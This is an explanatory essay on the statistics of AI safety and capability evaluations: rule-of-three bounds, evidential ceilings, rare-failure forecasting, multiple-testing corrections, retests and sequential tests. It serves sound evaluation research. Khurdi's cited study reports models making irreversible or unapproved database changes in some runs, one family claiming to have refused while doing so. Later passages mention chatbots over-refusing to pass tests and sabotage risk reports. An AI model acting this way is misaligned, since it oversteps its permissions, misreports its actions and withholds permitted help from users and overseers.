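Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the limits for ruling out the capability by benchmarks alone. It still concluded that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, based partly on staff members' impressions of its work on long tasks and on the staff survey, in which none of the 18 participants thought it could fully do the job.

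People outside Anthropic criticized the survey's threshold. Anthropic would have ruled the capability out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below a factor of three. Eight of the 18 participants could therefore have thought so without changing the verdict. Even a quarter of experienced users saying so would be considerable evidence of danger. A tail criterion would make more sense for ruling out a capability, for example that no more than one participant in ten may hold that view.

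The choice of the median also mattered. The median participant reported a productivity improvement of 100%, or twice normal output, but the mean improvement was 220%, or 3.2 times normal output. With the same limit of three times normal output, Opus 4.5 would have passed on the median and failed on the mean. The median is defensible because people judge their own productivity poorly and a few very high estimates can raise a mean. But those estimates might come from the people who had learned to use the model best.

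Anthropic planned to stop relying on these tests for later models. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In each report, it must argue that the model's goals, or the monitoring around the model, keep the risk acceptable, so Anthropic no longer needs to show that the capability is absent.

### A trial that ended just below its limit

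In a biology test for the same model, Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with access to Opus 4.5 had a mean score of 0.668, which was 1.97 times that of a control group with internet access only. The limit was 2 times. Anthropic also set a limit for critical errors, any one of which would probably ruin the protocol. Participants with the model made an average of 5.8 out of a possible 18, and an average below 4.5 would have been a warning sign.

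The first result, a factor of 1.97, was just below the limit of two. The control group's mean works out at about 0.339, and if it had been 0.334, the factor would have reached two. The model was below the limit under a point-estimate rule, but a confidence-bound rule would also require the upper bound to be below two, and no trial of ordinary size could show that with a measured value so close to the limit. Anthropic called the limits highly conservative, but also described its conclusion on biological weapons as less clear than it would like.

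*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends stricter statistics for trials of this kind, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A trial should be large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. To claim safety, researchers should use an equivalence test, which supports the claim only if the effect lies within limits chosen beforehand. They should not treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

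### What a clean test shows

When a test finds no harmful result at all, the measured rate is zero, and the evaluator has to ask how high the true rate could still be. As in the 59-run plan, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the probability of harm in each trial. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

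p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After ten clean trials, a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials.

Many compliant models fail this test. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the permitted rate, has a 45% chance of at least one harmful result in 299 trials. At 0.5%, the chance is 78%. A model passes at least 95% of the time only if its rate is at most about one in 5,800.

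Allowing a few failures in a longer test helps here too. With one harmful result allowed in 473 trials, the model with a rate of 0.2% fails 24% of the time, and with two allowed in 628 trials, it fails 13% of the time. Allowing failures makes sense for harms that society can tolerate at a low rate, such as rude answers. If a single success would prove a catastrophic capability, the model should fail after one success, however many other trials are clean.

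The bound also applies to costs. If every attempt costs the same and none succeeds, the expected cost per success is, with 95% confidence, at least a third of the money spent. The lower bound on an attacker's expected cost per success is therefore about $3,300 if a task remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts, but only 67 cents if it remains unsolved after $2.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at least as often as some safety threshold, and rejects that assumption only if there are too few successes to be compatible with that rate. A small test with no successes therefore proves little, whereas the common practice is to presume that a model lacks the capability until it succeeds. The paper gives exact tests for any number of trials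 and successes. A version that can stop early needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Twenty failed attempts, for example, cannot exclude a success rate of 13%. The models may have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations could not establish this at the implied thresholds.

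### Kaur's evidential ceiling

A bound does not tell an evaluator how much a clean test should change an opinion. For this, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model causes harm at a rate p or at half that rate. For n clean trials, the odds of the higher rate change by the factor

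[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

When a failure is rarer, a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence about its rate. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both are thought equally likely. If the model has no failures on the 520 prompts, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.07, and its probability falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

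The table lists how many clean trials Kaur calculates for three standards of evidence.

| Higher rate | To halve its odds | To reduce its odds tenfold | For a chance of under 5% that a model with this rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight test collections that Kaur examined are large enough for the 299-trial standard at 1%, but the largest has only 2,100 prompts, short of the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. If 100,000 trials are the most that anyone can run, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds of a rate below about one in 72,000. A chatbot at that rate would still give about 14 harmful answers per million questions. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, since nobody has good estimates.

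Benchmarks provide better evidence about frequent harms than their critics expect. When 520 prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate, a test with no harmful answers is stronger evidence than a test with one. Even one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five and the lower rate two or three. If the higher rate is below 0.13% and the lower rate is still half of it, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than none.

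These numbers depend on comparing a rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never causes harm, the trials needed to shift the odds would fall by about half, which would still leave a gap of several orders of magnitude. The assumption that trials are independent matters more. If AdvBench's 520 prompts consisted of groups of 25 variants with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 153 independent prompts.

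Evaluators also have to say what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found problematic answers to four of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 answers, and readers cannot work out what share of those answers was problematic.

Better attacks can get around the ceiling. For illustration, suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop ninefold, which would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign informative. To estimate that rate, a laboratory must try its attacks on a model known to have the capability,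 and Kaur finds that hardly any laboratories report doing so. The success rate against acceptable models is especially hard to measure.

An attack campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence for safety look far stronger than it is.

### Failures that appear in only some runs

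Clean runs can also mislead an evaluator who tries each task only once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine models work on 20 tasks in simulated company databases and compared each database before and after the run. Damage meant an irreversible change outside the task, such as deleting an unrelated record. In the held-out tests and those of the leading models, no task led to damage in every run.

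Among the four models used to develop the method, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations caused no damage 80% of the time. In tests on three further models the figure was 58%, but it covered only five combinations, fewer than the study's minimum. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, which involved a system change that needed a committee's approval. It made the change without approval in five of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. An evaluator would need 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing it.

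Spreading runs over many tasks is the best way to estimate an average, as the design effect shows, but finding an occasional failure on one critical task requires repeating that task. The evaluator must also check what the model did, because one family of models made the forbidden change while declaring that it had refused. A judge who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Khurdi used the same randomness setting throughout, so the frequencies may differ at other settings.

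More runs cannot make up for tests that are too easy or too weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. A theoretical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, places all dangers on one scale of severity. It uses the highest level that any test detects as its statistic, because testing is meant to give early warning. This statistic is a lower bound on the true level, so on average it underestimates that level.

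How far the estimate falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests. If they detect dangers at a constant rate of two per unit of severity, the estimate is too low by half a unit on average, and by more than one unit 14% of the time. If no test covers the most severe levels, the estimate stops rising while the models continue to improve. Using a single scale for severity is a strong simplification, because a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in hacking.

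### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A company may test a model with a thousand prompts and then serve millions of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge this gap with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They start from the fact that a prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer once might still produce one in a thousand or a million tries. They call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

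1. The evaluator estimates the elicitation probability of every prompt in the test, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by sampling many answers.
2. The evaluator converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
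4. The evaluator extends the line to the much smaller shares that matter after release.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in 100 million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, and a straight-line extrapolation halves it again each time prompts become ten times rarer. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then elicit the behavior about 1% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 10%. A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

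The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance that at least one user gets a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts requesting instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

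This is useful as a warning but too imprecise to decide a pass when the result is near the limit. Even a tenfold guard band would not cover every underestimate. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of useful help. They extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail.

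Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index distinguishes language models that have the same mean and the same average over their worst results. A higher tail index means that extreme values become rarer more slowly. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model appeared to raise the index of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

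The pilot had too little data in the tail, since only 100 of the 2,000 answers were above the cutoff. To detect a difference of 0.10 reliably, an evaluator needs at least 1,570 such answers per model, or about 31,400 prompts. The curve had passed a standard check of its fit to the data.

The scale of the scores also distorted the calculation. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and very toxic answers piled up just below it. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the tail index fell from about 0.9 to 1.2, which had suggested heavy tails, to between roughly 0 and −0.18.

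Zhou studied toxicity in four small open models, so the result does not refute the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who assume an index of zero rather than estimating it. But they fit their line to only ten points, and even 100 points gave misleading results in the pilot. An evaluator should at least check whether a second sample of prompts gives a similar forecast.

### Safety margins and safeguards in case of doubt

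Because none of these methods proves that a capability is absent, regulators and developers have started to add a safety margin. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks companies to include one when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, evaluations that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code lets each company decide how large the margin should be.

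Sampling error is the easiest part to calculate. If each problem counts as one trial, we could conclude with 95% confidence that Opus 4.5 would solve fewer than half of all problems like the 45 hard ones only if it had solved at most 16 of them. It solved 21. A 50% limit in the requirement therefore becomes a limit of about 36% in the test.

The other uncertainties are larger and harder to quantify. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. On "The Last Ones" alone, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in four by chance, but the "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely. The Decoder also reports that models got further with a larger token budget. A verdict reached in April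 with a small budget could therefore have been wrong by summer.

AISI likewise advises placing less confidence in an argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous as test results approach the threshold. A score of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 leaves almost no room for error of any kind.

Some developers apply safeguards whenever they cannot rule a capability out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with GPT-5.4 Thinking. This amounts to a confidence-bound rule that counts uncertainty against the model, and these developers knowingly accept the false alarms it produces. If such a developer required 299 clean trials, it would restrict 45% of models with a true rate of 0.2%, and its safeguards would refuse legitimate researchers without making anyone safer. These false alarms are easier to correct than a missed capability, because a developer can lift restrictions when better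 evidence arrives but cannot recall a weapon that its model helped someone build.

This practice is weak because it often depends on the developer's discretion. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its category for help with new biological or chemical weapons, yet it introduced protective measures for that risk, which the threshold did not require. A company that wants to conclude that a model falls short of such a category can point to a single missing step, but proving that the model qualifies would require an experiment that no laboratory could ethically run.

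Lower thresholds, based on results a trial can measure, would reduce this imbalance. A developer might commit to extra safeguards once participants finish a planning task in half the usual time with the model's help, or once experts need to correct only a few of its answers. The developer would then have to add safeguards without needing evidence that the model can help someone build a complete weapon.

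## Setting the limit from the costs of error, with several criteria and repeated tests

Being cautious when in doubt has a drawback if a developer restricts a harmless model or a certifier rejects a sound agent. Whether the caution is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of error does and on what share of the candidates are compliant.

Suppose 1,000 agents apply for a certificate that requires a success rate of 95%. Of these, 700 have a true success rate of 99% and 300 have a true rate of 90%. The certifier runs each agent 59 times. The table compares three pass criteria, and its last column shows the results if only 50 of the 1,000 agents had the 99% rate.

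| Pass criterion | Good agents that pass | Poor agents that pass | Share of passes that are compliant | The same share with only 50 good agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 387 | fewer than 1 | 99.8% | 94% |
| Measured rate of at least 95% (up to 2 failures) | 685 | 17 | 97.6% | 47% |
| At least half of runs succeed | 700 | 300 | 70% | 5% |

If no failures are allowed, a pass is almost always correct, but 313 compliant agents are not certified. Under the point-estimate rule, only 15 compliant agents miss out, but 17 poor agents are certified. Every agent passes under the median criterion, so a buyer cannot use the certificate to distinguish compliant agents from poor ones.

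If only 50 agents are good, the point-estimate rule certifies 49 good agents and 54 poor ones, while the strict rule certifies 28 good agents and 2 poor ones. A certifier who expects many poor agents therefore needs a stricter test to give buyers the same assurance that a certified agent is good.

### Weighing the two errors by cost

A decision rule can take the costs into account directly. The certifier passes an agent if

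probability that it is non-compliant × cost of a false acceptance ≤ probability that it is compliant × cost of a false rejection

Before the test, the odds that an agent is poor are 300 to 700, or 0.43. Each failed run multiplies these odds by 10, because a poor agent fails ten times as often as a good one. Each successful run multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. After 59 runs with no failures, the odds are 1 to 646, so passing the agent is the better choice unless a false acceptance is more than 646 times as bad as a false rejection. The next table gives this break-even ratio for other results.

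| Failures in 59 runs | Break-even cost ratio with 700 good agents in 1,000 | Break-even cost ratio with 50 good agents in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 646 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 59 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* suggests that a false acceptance often costs 5 to 10 times as much as a false rejection for consumer products, and at least 20 times as much for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft or medical devices. A false rejection mostly causes rework, extra inspection and delay. With 700 good agents, a cost ratio of 5 allows two failures, and a ratio of 10 or 20 allows one. With only 50 good agents, a ratio of 5 or 10 allows none, and at a ratio of 20 even 59 flawless runs are not enough, so the certifier would need 63.

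*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) states the rule as a probability. A manufacturer should approve a process if its probability of being unfit is at most

cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

At a cost ratio of 19, this is 5%. It refers to the probability that a particular agent is non-compliant given its result, unlike the 5% in the 59-run plan. The paper describes guard bands as rough approximations of this rule.

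Kaur applies the same reasoning to safety tests that find no harmful answers. The loss ratio is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The evidence threshold is then

threshold = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

A clean result justifies release if it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this threshold or less. As in Kaur's evidential ceiling, an unsafe model causes harm at a given rate, and an acceptable model causes it at half that rate.

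For a product that can do little harm, the loss ratio might be 2. At even prior odds the threshold is then 0.5, and meeting it takes 138 clean prompts if the higher harm rate is 1%. If the model is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing, the threshold rises to 2, and a clean test of any length meets it.

For a severe hazard, Kaur uses a loss ratio of 100 at even odds, which gives a threshold of 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Existing test collections are far too small for the two lower rates.

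### The objection that nobody knows the costs

All of this requires numbers that people dispute. Kaur calls the base rates of rare harms "contested and largely unmeasured". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that discussions of AI safety usually take place before any harm has occurred. People therefore infer how severe a harm would be, which makes it hard to define an acceptable level of risk.

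The rule is also easy to abuse. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer who puts the odds that its model is unsafe at 1 to 100 gets a threshold of 1 and needs almost no evidence. Developers have a reason to choose such numbers, because they bear all of the loss from a delay but often only part of the loss from an accident.

However, choosing a criterion implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if the evaluator doesn't state one. A certifier who faces the 700 good agents and allows two failures is acting as if a false acceptance were at most 5.3 times as bad as a false rejection. If the certifier says it is actually 20 times as bad, the limit is wrong by the certifier's own standard. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to publish this loss ratio and the prior odds along with the result, so that critics can challenge them.

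An explicit rule can also show that a dispute doesn't affect the choice of threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) multiplies the cost ratio by the prior odds and recommends checking over what range of this product a threshold remains the best choice. In the first population, allowing one failure is the best rule for every cost ratio between 5.3 and 59, so people who put the ratio at 6 and people who put it at 50 can agree on the test.

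For clean tests, Kaur's sample sizes also depend less on the cost ratio than on the harm rate, so the dispute over how bad a harm is matters less than the dispute over how common it is. Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of clean prompts required from 915 to 1,372 at a harm rate of 1%, while a harm rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts.

### Several criteria at once

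Most certificates have more than one criterion, and false rejections accumulate across them. If each criterion independently fails 5% of compliant systems, ten criteria together fail 40% of them and twenty fail 64%. Three independent median limits, each failing half of the field, together fail 87.5%.

Correlation between the criteria reduces this effect, because a system that does well on one criterion usually does well on others. If the scores follow bell curves and each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, 75% of systems fail at least one of three limits set at the median. At a correlation of 0.9, 61% do. With perfect correlation, 50% would still fail, the same share as with one median limit, so correlation cannot correct a limit that is wrong for a single criterion.

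Statisticians often handle multiple tests by making each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so ten tests with a total error of 5% get 0.5% each. Whether a certifier should apply it to false acceptances depends on how the results combine into a verdict.

If a system must meet every criterion, the correction is unnecessary. A non-compliant system misses at least one requirement, and it fails the test of that requirement 95% of the time. Adding more tests can only make it harder to pass.

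Zhang, Wu and Qian checked this for model updates in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026). In their setup, a new model may replace the old one only if it is not worse by more than a set tolerance on any "slice" of its work, such as a language or a group of customers. They simulated an update that just exceeded the tolerance on one of 32 slices and was better than the old model on the others. A rule that required statistical evidence for every slice, without correction, released this update 2.6% of the time. With the correction, the rule released it 0.05% of the time, which is more protection than required and makes false rejections more common.

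They also tried the opposite rule, which releases an update unless a test proves harm. It released the harmful update 93% of the time with one slice and 99.7% with 32, because the correction made harm harder to prove with more slices. The simulated loss was only slightly above the tolerance (0.022 against 0.020), so a badly degraded model would pass much less often.

When every criterion must be met, false rejections are the errors that need correcting. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify corrects for them in experiments that compare two versions of a product. For measures that must not get worse, Spotify keeps the significance level unchanged and makes the experiment large enough that a sound change is likely to pass all the tests.

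The same approach works for agents. Under the 181-run plan, which allows four failures, 3.6% of agents with a 99% success rate fail. If agents must pass ten such tests, one for each criterion, 31% of those that succeed 99% of the time on every criterion fail at least one. Using 260 runs and allowing up to seven failures per criterion reduces that share to 5%, and a non-compliant agent still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

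*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that when all the tests must succeed, an evaluator may relax each one to make up for their low joint power. This is safe only if poor systems tend to miss several requirements at once, because a system with one serious flaw would be more likely to pass under the relaxed tests.

When any one alarm counts, however, twenty independent monitors that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise at least one for 64% of sound systems. The FDA gives a similar warning about drug trials that measure many outcomes. To keep the overall rate at or below 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows each of the twenty monitors a false alarm rate of only 0.25%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which describes parallel detectors for changes in the inputs to safety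 filters, also offers the Šidák correction, which allows 0.256% but, unlike Bonferroni, assumes the detectors are independent.

The Bonferroni correction can be too strict if the tests overlap. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models that answered the same questions and compared them in all six pairs. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 26.5% of the time. In the simulation the rate was 19.2%, because the scores were correlated. The correction lowered it to 4.2%.

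Tests for dangerous capabilities can fall into either category. A developer that releases a model only after ruling out all ten capabilities on a list needs no correction. But a developer that publishes a separate claim for each capability it rules out has ten chances to be wrong, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for this. With a Bonferroni correction, showing that a success rate is below 1% takes 528 trials without a success per capability, instead of 299.

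### Retests and picking the best version

A poor system with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tries and a 64% chance in twenty. If a certificate records only that the system passed, readers can't tell how many attempts were made.

Retests help compliant systems. An agent with a 99% success rate fails the 59-run test 45% of the time, but it fails two such tests in a row only 20% of the time. Allowing a retest also raises the pass probability of an agent at exactly 95% from 5% to 9%. A single test of 124 runs that allows up to two failures does better on both counts, failing the 99% agent 13% of the time and passing the 95% agent 5% of the time. It needs only six more runs than two 59-run tests.

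A certifier that wants to allow retests can divide the permitted 5% error among the attempts in advance. If the first attempt gets half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, an agent would need 72 flawless runs at the first attempt, 86 at the second and 99 at the third. Even with unlimited attempts, a non-compliant agent would have at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

Zhang, Wu and Qian recommend a simpler rule. If an update fails, the developer keeps the old model and the attempt ends. A repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs new test data, unless the developer announced in advance a valid plan for repeated testing. Otherwise the developer could adjust the model to the test examples without making it better at anything else.

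A retest should also cover every criterion. Suppose a system is poor on two independent criteria and has a 5% chance of passing each in any round. If it must pass both in the same round, it has a 1.2% chance of succeeding within five rounds. If it can keep a pass from an earlier round, the chance is 5.1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect for agents that attempt a dangerous task in four steps. After ten failed trials at each step, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single steps, provided that every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same trials support that bound for only 10 attempts.

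Testing many versions of a model and keeping one that passes has the same effect as retesting. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, a developer had 100 candidates that were all slightly too poor. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test put a poor model into use 97.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates' results were independent. Successive checkpoints (saved versions from one training run) resemble each other, so testing many of them would raise the error rate less in practice. The developer can avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on separate data and then testing it once.

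Public rankings face the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few preferred companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. A limit set on this scale would therefore favour companies that could submit more variants.

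### Tests that can stop early

A test with a fixed number of runs continues even when the outcome is already clear. But an evaluator who checks an ordinary confidence bound after every run, and stops as soon as it meets the limit, gives the system many chances to pass by luck. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) propose fixing the number of checks beforehand and applying the same stricter standard at each. With five checks and a total error rate of 5%, each check uses a significance level of about 1.6%. A Bonferroni correction would set it at 1%, but a milder correction is enough because the checks share much of their data.

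Arviv and colleagues tested their method on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping when the confidence interval reached ±2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score, and an interval this wide could not distinguish an agent at 94% from one at 96%. Their more useful proposal for pass criteria is to stop testing once there is enough confidence that a model is above or below the limit.

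The sequential probability ratio test, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to dangerous capabilities, allows a check after every run. Applied to an agent, it compares two success rates, such as 99% and 95%:

1. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1.
2. Every success multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042. Every failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. The agent passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. These bounds keep both errors at about 5%.

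An agent without failures passes after 72 runs, and one with a single failure passes after 112. Three failures in the first 48 runs end the test. A good agent needs about 110 runs on average, compared with 181 under the fixed plan with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction, of up to 40%, for models that truly lack a capability.

The saving is smaller for borderline systems. Results from an agent at about 97.5% favor neither rate, so its test can take well over 181 runs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also finds that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the decision is. An evaluator with a fixed budget must also decide in advance what to do if the money runs out before the ratio reaches either bound.

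Bayesian methods, which update a prior belief with each result, seem to avoid the problem of repeated checks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that their conclusions are valid whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping, although they may not hold if the evaluator chooses later questions based on earlier answers or the model changes during the test. This validity depends on the prior belief and does not guarantee that at most 5% of non-compliant systems pass. A certifier who has promised that figure still has to check the stopping rule.

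### Why developers aim above the limit

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% nearly always fails the 59-run test, so developers have to aim higher, and each additional criterion raises the target. For a 95% chance of passing, an agent needs a true success rate of 99.91% if there is one such test. If there are ten criteria, each with its own test, it needs 99.991% on each, or about one failure in 11,500 runs.

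A developer can raise the chance of passing by using a longer test as well as by improving the system. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs passes the 59-run test 55% of the time and the 181-run test 96% of the time. If a run costs $10, the longer test costs $1,220 more. Eliminating nine tenths of the agent's failures would probably cost far more.

Sometimes no improvement is large enough to pass a test. Zhang, Wu and Qian also tested updates to a small model that reads handwritten digits. Every candidate failed, although several were slightly more accurate on average than the old model. The test had only about 36 examples per digit and used a very cautious bound, so a candidate would have had to beat the old model by about 38 percentage points on every digit. This was impossible because the old model was already about 95% accurate.

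Users benefit from the extra quality because the agent fails less often. But buyers for whom a 95% success rate is enough pay for 99.9%, and they wait longer for it. Some of the harm never appears in the test records, because a developer whose compliant agent succeeds 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of passing the 59-run test and may not apply.

Developers may also gain their margin by making the system worse in ways the test doesn't measure. An agent succeeds more often if it hands every difficult case to a person, and a chatbot gives fewer harmful answers if it refuses more questions, including harmless ones. A certifier can prevent this by limiting refusals and handovers, but some compliant systems will fail this additional criterion by chance.
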